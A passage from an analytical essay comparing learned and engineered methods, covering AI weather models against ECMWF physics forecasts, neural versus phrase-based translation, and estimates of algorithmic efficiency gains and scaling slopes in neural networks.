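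In 2015, ECMWF's most detailed model had two million columns of grid points, spaced 16 km apart. A ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps of ten minutes each, or about 2.9 billion column calculations. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of columns. It usually also requires steps half as long, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross too much of the grid in one step. The amount of arithmetic therefore rises about eightfold, and going from 16 km to 1 km would multiply it by about 4,000.

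Physics forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of useful range per decade. The six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. Computing power grew about a hundredfold per decade over the same period. But Bauer and colleagues also credit better science and better observations, and say the contributions are hard to separate.

Comparing the same physics model on two grids gives a rough idea of how much accuracy improves with compute. *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (Rasp and Thuerey, 2020) lists the model's errors for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which is about 5.5 km up and describes the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. At five days, the error is 463 on a 210 km grid and 334 on a 10 km grid. If compute rises with the cube of the resolution, the finer run takes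 about 9,000 times as much compute for a 28% lower error. That implies a slope of 0.036, almost the same as the 0.0355 that Thompson and colleagues found in historical temperature forecasts. The true slope may be lower, because nobody had tuned the model for the coarse grid.

Chaos also limits how far ahead any method can forecast. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that mid-latitude weather is predictable for about 15 days at most, while forecasts are currently useful for about ten. About half of the missing five days would have to come from better models and half from better analyses of the atmosphere's initial state.

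### From behind to ahead on common scores

A learned weather model replaces the physics equations with a neural network. It is usually trained on ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that reconstructs decades of past weather by combining old observations with forecasts from one version of its physics model. The network typically learns to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and longer forecasts are made by using each prediction as the input for the next.

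Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) created *WeatherBench* to compare learned forecasting models on a common benchmark. One of the first such models, from 2018, did not beat even a physics model on a similarly coarse grid. The table shows root mean squared errors from Rasp and Thuerey's paper, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Pressure height, 3 days (m²/s²) | Pressure height, 5 days (m²/s²) | Surface temperature, 5 days (°C) | Rain, 5 days (mm) |
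|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the time of year | 816 | 816 | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Physics, 210 km grid | 268 | 463 | 2.44 | – |
| Physics, 10 km grid | 154 | 334 | 1.77 | 2.59 |
| Learned, separate network for each lead time | 268 | 523 | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Learned, one network for all lead times | 284 | 499 | 1.92 | 2.33 |

By interpolation, the learned three-day forecast of pressure height was about as accurate as a physics forecast for 4.3 days ahead. The learned method was therefore 1.3 days behind, or 13 years of progress at the physics models' usual pace of one day per decade.

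For rain, the learned method already appears to beat the physics model in 2020, but so does the average for the time of year. This crossing results from scoring forecasts by squared error, which penalises a forecast twice for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place, once where it rained and once where it didn't, and so favours vague forecasts. Rasp and Thuerey noted that their five-day rain forecasts contained no extreme events.

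Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, were the first learned models to convincingly overtake physics models. According to WeatherBench 2, by 2023 both had lower errors than ECMWF's best single physics forecast on many standard measures, using grids of about 30 km. Results for surface weather were more mixed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that, on 2020 data over land, GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi beat the physics forecast of temperature at most lead times, while Pangu-Weather did not. All three did better on wind.

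These tests favoured the learned models in two ways. The learned models started from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the forecast begins. Live forecasts don't have these extra observations, which changed GraphCast's error by up to 5%. Training the networks to minimise squared error also led them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas a single physics run shows only one. Averaging the 50 members of the physics ensemble removes this difference. Rasp and colleagues report in WeatherBench 2 that the leading single-forecast learned models beat that average only for the first three to six days.

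Comparing ensembles with ensembles is fairer. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces many possible forecasts instead of one average. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored an operational version of GenCast and its successor, WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. Both models started from ECMWF's operational analyses. The researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole range of predicted values with the outcome. Three days ahead, the GenCast version scored 17% better than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 25% better.

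However, weather services rarely issue raw physics forecasts. They first correct the forecasts with statistics fitted to past errors, so the result is a mixture of engineered and learned methods. A simple correction of this kind improved the physics ensemble by 14%, which leaves the GenCast version only 3% or 4% ahead and WeatherNext 2 about 13% ahead.

ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that its medium-range errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than the physics model's. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. At a slope of 0.036, the physics model would need about 20 times as much compute to lower its error by 10%, which would take between six and seven years at the historical rate of growth.

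The physics model was still improving. An upgrade in November 2024 improved its ensemble forecasts of the upper atmosphere more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Meanwhile, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and several similar models had lost a little skill over the previous year.

AIFS later outperformed ECMWF's physics models on more variables. According to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), AIFS forecasts of wave height had about 10% less error than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, an improvement of roughly one day of lead time. When ECMWF launched the second version of AIFS in May 2026, it reported better forecasts than the upgraded physics model for waves and snow cover.

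There is therefore no single crossing date. The years below are when each learned system appeared or entered service, though some tests used weather data from earlier years.

| Variable and comparison | Learned method ahead | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, squared error | 2020 | The seasonal average did about as well |
| Upper atmosphere, against a single physics forecast | by 2023 | Some advantage from ERA5 and averaging |
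| Surface temperature, against a single physics forecast | 2023 | GraphCast and FuXi, but not Pangu-Weather |
| Most surface and upper-air variables, ECMWF's operational ensembles | 2025 | Typical error reduction of 5–15% |
| Position of tropical cyclones, ECMWF | 2025 | Applies to average position error |
| Waves and snow cover, ECMWF | 2026 | Second version of AIFS |
| Strength of tropical cyclones, ECMWF | not by 2025 | AIFS makes storms too weak |

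### Running compute, training compute and the cost of the data

Learned models have their largest advantage when the comparison counts only the compute used to run a forecast. A 15-day physics forecast on a 9 km grid takes 52 minutes on 64 computers with 128 processor cores each. GraphCast takes about a minute on one specialised chip. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), citing ECMWF, reports that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy than a physics model. Coarser grids may account for some of the advantage. GraphCast's grid is 2.5 times coarser than the one used by ECMWF's best physics model, and by the cube rule a physics forecast on the coarser grid would need about 16 times less compute.

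The order reverses at the low end when the axis is training compute. A physics model needs no training, so its curve is flat, and a learned model with too little training does worse. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 chips, which is as much chip time as 1.3 million of its own forecasts. If each of those forecasts takes a thousandth of the compute of a physics forecast, training takes about as much compute as 1,300 physics forecasts.

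Including the compute used to produce the training data requires a rougher estimate. By Bauer and colleagues' figures for 2015, producing an analysis for a 12-hour window took about 650 million grid calculations, slightly less than a quarter of the number in a ten-day forecast. The years from 1979 to 2017, on which many learned models trained, contain about 28,500 such windows. At the 2015 rate, reanalysing them would take as much compute as 6,400 ten-day physics forecasts. This estimate may be too high, because ERA5 has a coarser grid than the 2015 model, but it leaves out the observations themselves and the decades of work on the physics model.

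| Costs included | Learned model's initial cost, in physics forecasts | Time to recover it at 100 forecasts a day | At 2 forecasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | 0 | immediate | immediate |
| Running and training | 1,300 | 13 days | almost 2 years |
| Running, training and reanalysis | 7,700 | 11 weeks | over 10 years |

A centre that runs a 50-member ensemble twice a day produces a hundred forecasts daily and quickly recovers even the full cost, whereas a small user might take a decade. In practice, the small user can download a trained model. Many developers share ERA5, which also has other uses, so counting the whole archive towards one model's cost overstates that cost. But leaving it out hides the learned method's dependence on physics models.

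Learned models still depend on physics models after training. AIFS and GraphCast start each forecast from an up-to-date analysis, which ECMWF's physics model helps to produce. If producing an analysis takes a quarter as much computation as a physics forecast, including it reduces the saving in computation on a single forecast from 1,000-fold to about fivefold. For 50 forecasts from the same analysis, the saving is still about 170-fold, so learned models are especially efficient for large ensembles.

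Changes to the physics model can also worsen a learned model's forecasts. ECMWF trained the second version of the AIFS ensemble on ERA5 and then on its own more recent analyses. The physics model changed in May 2026. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new AIFS ensemble, starting from the new analyses, did worse in some respects than the old one starting from the old analyses, with the greatest losses in the Arctic. Training on data from a prototype of the new physics version recovered some of the lost performance.

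Developers are trying to make learned models less dependent on analyses produced with physics models. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that takes in satellite images directly and learns from weather stations, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour. The model still starts from two ECMWF analyses. The paper acknowledges that models trained only on analyses inherit their biases, particularly for rain and surface temperature.

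### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A physics model's equations still apply when the weather is unlike anything on record, but a network may not have learned how such weather behaves. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the record high temperature, low temperature and wind speed for each patch of land outside Antarctica in each calendar month. ERA5's data for 2020 contain 162,751 values above the heat records, 32,991 below the cold records and 53,345 above the wind records.

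In these cases, ECMWF's single physics forecast had lower errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times, especially short ones. The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models predicted too few records, and they underestimated heat records by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data. An earlier study, *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), had also found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too cold during the June 2021 heat wave in the American Northwest.

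Two replies published in October 2026 point out that all three learned models predict an average. Suppose a perfect forecaster expects 38°C on average, with anything from 35°C to 41°C possible. If a researcher looks only at the days that reached 41°C, the forecast was always three degrees too low, and the hotter the days chosen, the larger the shortfall. A growing underestimate alone therefore does not show that a model cannot extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues knew about this selection problem and also compared cases in which both GraphCast and the physics model had predicted a record. The physics model did better there too. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, made a similar comparison for heat records and found that which model did better depended on the dataset used as the truth.

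The replies compared ensembles instead. Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). They defined heat records against the same years that Zhang and colleagues used and tested forecasts for 2022.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over raw physics, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
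|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast version | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the learned ensembles did, but this was partly because it predicted about 40% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number.

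The ranking of forecasts for record heat depends on the reference data. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but share only 317,268. Judged against ERA5, the raw physics ensemble did better than both learned ensembles on record heat three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again did better, by 7% and 10% at three days and by 16% and 19% at three and a half. This result is more persuasive because neither learned model had trained directly on the station readings, although both analyses use them.

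Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on a coarser grid and included cold and wind records. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles' two-day forecasts were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. At ten days, their advantage was only 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind records, three of the four were 16% to 19% better at two days, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three were no longer better than the physics ensemble for wind speeds far beyond the old record.

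Forecasts of heat far beyond the old record are the hardest to judge. The learned ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the physics ensemble two days ahead, but mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The test year contained only 28 such cases, counting each place and time separately. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's.

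The replies refute the broad claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond the historical record. Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to face similar difficulties because they train on the same data, but these ensembles do not seem to do worse than the physics ensemble on moderate heat and cold records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds that even single learned forecasts often contain more information about extremes than the physics forecast, once both receive the same statistical recalibration. Without recalibration, a single learned forecast will still tend to underestimate a record.

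The physics model also still leads on some measures. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, which forecast did better on temperature depended on the reference data, but the physics forecast had smaller errors against observed wind records whichever reference they used. Learned models now predict the position of tropical cyclones better on average, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports an exception for storms that change direction suddenly. The weakness of AIFS's storms may be partly due to its training data. Google has since trained a model on cyclone observations as well as analyses, and Rasp and colleagues describe it as the new state of the art in operational cyclone forecasting for the 2025 season.

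### What moved the learned curve

The weather record supports two of the four claims in the crossing-curves model. Learned models clearly started out behind physics models, and they improved faster over calendar time, closing a gap equivalent to 13 years of physics-model progress in about three years. The record doesn't support the claim that the engineered method plateaus, because the physics model was still improving when AIFS overtook it. The two methods also lack a natural common axis, because learned models use compute mainly for training and physics models use it mainly for running forecasts.

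The claim that the curves stay fixed fits the evidence least well, because growth in training compute alone cannot explain the improvement in learned forecasts. Rasp and Thuerey trained each network for about a day on one graphics processor, while Pangu-Weather trained for 16 days on 192 of them, using about 3,000 times as many processor-hours. But FuXi trained for only eight days on eight processors, about a fiftieth of Pangu-Weather's processor-hours. Its processors were newer and faster, though not by nearly enough to make up the difference. FuXi still beat the physics forecast of surface temperature at most lead times, which Pangu-Weather had not done.

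More years of training data cannot explain the rise either. Rasp and Thuerey trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and Pangu-Weather was trained on the same archive up to 2017. In 2020, enlarging the network was bringing smaller gains, and Rasp and Thuerey suspected that performance had a ceiling with that amount of data. The later models passed that supposed ceiling with almost the same years of data, but they used new architectures and a much finer grid, with about a million points instead of 2,048. The apparent plateau was specific to one design, as it was with convolutional networks for images.

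Researchers have only recently begun to measure how individual learned weather models scale. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ten times as much training data cut the error measure of one model, Aurora, by a factor of up to 3.2. This slope of about 0.5 is not comparable to the physics model's 0.036, because it describes a training objective as data grows, while the physics model's slope describes a five-day forecast as running compute grows. Yu and colleagues also found that, at a fixed training budget, more data helped more than a larger network.

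*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) states that earlier studies make it hard to separate the effect of scale from choices of architecture and data. The same difficulty arises in comparing successive operational models. WeatherNext 3 has a wider and deeper network than WeatherNext 2, 20 more years of ERA5 data, a finer grid and new kinds of observations, so its improvement does not show how much any one of these changes contributed.

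## Moving along a curve and shifting it

Developers can help a learned method catch up with an engineered one by giving it more compute or data, which moves it along its curve, or by improving its algorithm, training recipe or set of examples, which shifts the curve. The developers of learned weather models did both within a few years.

The compute-equivalent gain puts moving along a curve and shifting it on one scale. Suppose a network must reach an error of 10% to overtake an engineered system. Its present recipe needs 64 units of compute to get there, and its developers have 4. They can increase their compute sixteenfold, or look for a recipe that reaches 10% with 4 units, which would be a compute-equivalent gain of 64/4, or 16. They can also combine a fourfold increase in compute with a fourfold gain. In all three cases the network overtakes the engineered system, and a chart of the best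 error in each year would look the same.

Researchers can tell whether a method won because of a larger budget or a better recipe by running old methods with new resources, as Fichte and colleagues did with logic solvers. If the developers only raised the budget, the old recipe is the one that won, but if they only improved the recipe, the old one would still lose with the same 4 units.

### A crossing in machine translation

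In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles compared a neural network with a phrase-based system, the kind of program neural networks were then replacing. A phrase-based system cuts a sentence into short phrases, finds possible translations for each, and chooses the combination and order that score best. They trained both systems on 385.7 million English words paired with Spanish translations, then on half of that, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. They scored translations of news stories with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation.

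| English words in training data | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | – |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | – |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

The curves cross at about 15 million words. With the smallest sample, the network produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the original. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. With about 6 million words, its translations became respectable.

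The neural system starts behind the phrase-based one and improves faster, as in the textbook picture of a learned method, but much of its apparent advantage in slope comes from its very poor start. Koehn and Knowles described the neural curve as much steeper, and most of that steepness is below 24.1 million words. Up to that point, each doubling of the data added about 4 points to the neural score and 1.4 to the phrase-based score. Above it, each doubling added about 1.4 and 0.9 points, respectively.

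Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the network did terribly at the start of the curve because its settings were wrong. Koehn and Knowles had used settings typical of large datasets for every dataset size. Sennrich and Zhang took 159,000 sentence pairs from German–English transcripts of TED talks, about 3.2 million English words, and halved the sample five times, to 100,000 words. They began with a network much like Koehn and Knowles's from 2017 and improved it in steps.

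| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, 2017 settings | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| With general improvements to design and training | 7.20 | 31.93 |
| With a smaller vocabulary of word pieces | 12.10 | – |
| With smaller training batches | 12.40 | 31.97 |
| With heavy dropout, including of whole words | 15.87 | 33.60 |
| With further tuning | 16.57 | 32.80 |

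The smaller vocabulary helped because a network cannot learn much about a word piece it has seen only a few times. Splitting rare pieces into shorter, more common ones gives the network more examples of each. Dropout made it harder for it to memorise the small sample.

The retuned network beat the phrase-based system at every sample size. In this experiment the untuned network was still behind at 3.2 million words, so retuning moved the crossing, if the curves cross at all, from above 3.2 million words to below 100,000. That is a shift of at least 32-fold with no new data. Several of the techniques, including dropout and layer normalisation, had already been published when Koehn and Knowles ran their comparison, so even the 2017 crossing depended on which of the available techniques they used.

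The lead at 100,000 words is only 0.7 points, about three times the variation between training runs, but a test on Korean makes it more convincing. Sennrich and Zhang applied the settings they had chosen for the smallest German sample to about 90,000 Korean–English sentence pairs. The retuned network scored 10.37, the phrase-based system 6.57 and the untuned network 2.93.

After retuning, the neural method still improved faster than the phrase-based system, but by a smaller margin. Between 100,000 and 3.2 million words, each doubling of the German data added 5.1 BLEU points to the untuned network's score, 3.2 to the retuned network's and 2.1 to the phrase-based system's. The settings therefore explain the low start but only part of the difference in slope. However, BLEU points per doubling are not exponents and do not measure floors.

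Sennrich and Zhang worked mainly on the neural system. They optimised the weights of the phrase-based system but did not look for new ways to improve it on small samples. They also read the 2017 plot differently, putting the crossing at more than 100 million words. That figure probably refers to the phrase-based system in the last column of the first table, which had two billion words of additional Spanish text. Sennrich and Zhang point out that such data can also help a neural system.

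The phrase-based system was itself largely a learned method. Software learned which words correspond from translated sentences and which word sequences are likely from more text, then set the weights that balance these components. People had designed the components and how they fit together. The takeover is therefore an example of a flexible learned method passing a more structured one, and is not evidence of how a system of hand-written grammar rules would have improved.

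Where the curves cross also depends on the text being tested. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on about 160 million words of mixed text, ten times the amount at which the Spanish curves crossed. The network did better than the phrase-based system on medical documents and film subtitles, worse on legal and software texts, and equally well on translations of the Koran. Even the network trained on all the Spanish data did worse than the phrase-based system on sentences of 60 or more word pieces.

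### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

Translation researchers changed the recipe on one side of a comparison, while the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried old and new recipes with old and new amounts of data. In 2022 he rebuilt a convolutional network from 1989 that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 tiny images. Training had originally taken three days on a workstation, but took about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

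The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, against 102 in the original paper. He then added techniques that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989, without making the network larger:

- A different output layer and way of measuring error left 87 mistakes, slightly more than before.
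- A modern training algorithm cut them to 72.
- Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, with more passes over the data, cut them to 43.
- Dropout, a simpler activation function and still more passes cut them to 32.

He also trained both recipes on 50,000 images, about seven times as many.

| Recipe | Mistakes with 7,291 images | Mistakes with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 82 | 54 |
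| Modern | 32 | 24 |

Applying modern techniques to the old data removed 61% of the mistakes, while training the old recipe on more data removed 34%. If the old recipe kept improving at the rate implied by its two scores, it would need about 75 times the original data to reach 32 mistakes. This estimate is very rough, because two scores can't show whether the mistakes would level off, and a few digits classified correctly by luck would change it considerably.

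The modern recipe took almost four times as much training compute, but Karpathy checked that additional passes did little for the original recipe. Little of the gain therefore came from moving along the original curve, and the new techniques were what made the extra compute useful. He then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a larger network and a faster computer.

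Karpathy also tried a newer architecture, a tiny vision transformer of about the same size, but could not get it to match the convolutional network. Someone who had invented the vision transformer in 1989 might reasonably have abandoned it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites Karpathy's result as a sign that older architectures can be more efficient at small scale.

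### How much less compute later methods need

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much training compute successive methods needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They used AlexNet's level on ImageNet, where the right label was among the network's five guesses for 79.1% of pictures. They retrained later networks from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that level.

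EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute to reach the target than AlexNet, from 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes over the images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, somewhat slower than the time trend that Thompson and colleagues found in published ImageNet models. Translation improved faster, with a transformer from 2017 matching a recurrent network from 2014 using 61 times less compute.

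The 44-fold figure depends on small decisions. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been only 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly during training often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by two to four times without meaningfully changing its final accuracy.

The ratio also depends on the target. During training, the network VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet achieved, but VGG-11's final accuracy was higher. Its compute-equivalent gain over AlexNet is therefore below 1 up to AlexNet's best accuracy and has no finite value beyond that.

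For the same reason, this method cannot measure the original takeover in image recognition. The count starts with AlexNet, which achieved something no earlier system had. Hernandez and Brown believe that matching it by scaling up earlier methods would have taken far more compute, so the 44-fold figure may strongly understate the period's progress. They did not estimate how much more, and they warn that such comparisons sometimes yield astronomical numbers with little meaning. If the hand-designed systems' error had leveled off above AlexNet's, no amount of compute would have let them match it.

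Ho and colleagues analyzed published results instead of retraining models. Their dataset covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and included each model's size, amount of training text and date. They fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as a constant percentage increase in both model size and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months.

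At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added, better methods therefore supplied about two fifths of the combined growth, and more compute supplied the rest. A separate calculation attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and data.

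The 22,000-fold figure rests on the assumption that better methods shift the curve without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the slopes could change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred version. So data from more than two hundred models spread over a decade were not enough to tell whether the curve had shifted or become steeper.

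### Recurrent networks and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally by replacing the components of a small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time with older versions. Better placement of the step that rescales signals inside the network accounted for a factor of 1.87, a better training algorithm for 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order for 1.44 and a newer activation function for 1.17.

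These gains do not multiply. If they did, reversing four changes made since 2017 would have undone a gain of about 3.6 times, but it undid a gain of only 1.33 times. Going back to a recurrent network, the LSTM, would have undone a gain of 21.7 times, but it undid 7.9. A likely reason is that researchers had chosen the modern components to work together, so putting one old part into a new network does more harm than the part did in networks of its own time. Together, all the tested changes therefore explained less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Published estimates for changes that could not be tested, such as better data, added less than another tenfold.

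That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they looked for improvements that become more valuable as compute grows. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on web text. These runs produced the slopes mentioned earlier, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these slopes, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's compute-equivalent gain by about 2.4. The measured gain was about 8-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one.

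An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in its input. This may be why the LSTM gains less from additional compute. Hestness and colleagues had found equal slopes for word prediction, but they compared only recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech in which transformers had steeper curves than LSTMs.

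Dividing compute differently between model size and data produced another gain that grows with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice reduces performance slightly at moderate scale and increasingly at larger scales. The advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had based it on models that were too small.

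Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for training compute in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate is a factor of about 6.5. It may reflect better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or uncertainty in the slopes.

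If this is right, what looked like ten years of steady invention was mostly one invention whose benefit grew each year because budgets were growing. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, like the Switch Transformer, efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. It does not rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, assuming the models have a constant twofold advantage over it.

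The extrapolation is the weak point because it reaches far beyond the data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, the largest transformer in the experiment took about 2×10^17 operations to train, and the 2023 figures assume about 65,000 times as many. As described earlier, a modest change in the difference between the slopes changes the total by a factor of more than 70. Ho and colleagues, whose method gives transformers the same slope as other networks, estimated the transformers' advantage at 6.6-fold for 10^22 operations, about a fiftieth of the extrapolated 352. The two estimates make slightly different comparisons, but the assumption about slopes probably explains much of the disagreement.

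The wrong settings may also have hurt the LSTM's performance, as they did the 2017 translation network's. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate at different sizes and found that a single layer worked better than two. But they acknowledge that extensive tuning at every scale could improve its slope, and that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers properly. On the other hand, their networks read only 128 tokens at a time, and Ho and colleagues note that the transformer's advantage may be larger on longer texts.

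### Estimates and disputes in 2026

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), co-written by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports a cleaner experiment of the kind Karpathy tried with digits. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

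At the largest budget, six years of improvements in training text gave a 12-fold compute-equivalent gain, and six years of improvements in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 text was web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text came from a far larger web crawl, which its developers filtered with a program trained to recognise useful pages.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the combined compute-equivalent gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Together, the new recipe and the new text improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined components.

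Patel and Han both expect the balance to change at larger scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one may do better with a bigger and less carefully filtered collection. Many improvements to models do little at 10^19 operations because they are meant to prevent training from breaking down at much larger budgets. They therefore warn against concluding that model research mattered little.

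Estimates of the yearly rate still vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess includes training after the initial phase on text, which most earlier estimates and Patel and Han's experiment leave out.

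Ho acknowledges that his earlier paper assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho calls this objection potentially devastating. He also doubts that his own tenfold figure applies to the past. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although their designs are not very different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain part of this increase, but he is not convinced that they explain all of it.

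Estimates that agree may not measure the same quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months. Two are for the compute needed to train a model. The third is for the cost of running one, which can fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

Evidence also suggests that the list of scale-dependent improvements is too short. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20, both growing with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but neither fits the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought also calculates, from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, that with compute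 fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

If a method's advantage appears only at scale, researchers with small budgets may miss it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argued that the most important recent innovations work best with a lot of compute. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the three largest advances the article identified had all begun at tiny scale. Both claims can be true, since the transformer was ahead of the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest fitted runs. A small experiment could therefore have identified it as better without showing how much better it would become.

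### Why one takeover does not reveal the slopes

Suppose a learned method has an error of 0.5 and an engineered one stays at 0.25. Some years later, after training compute has grown 100-fold, the learned method also reaches 0.25. If its error has no floor, and improvements to the method shift the curve without changing its slope, every row of this table fits that history equally well.

| Slope of the learned method | Compute-equivalent gain from better methods | Error of the old recipe with the new compute | Error of the new recipe with another 100 times the compute |
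|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.075 | 100 times | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 times | 0.40 | 0.20 |

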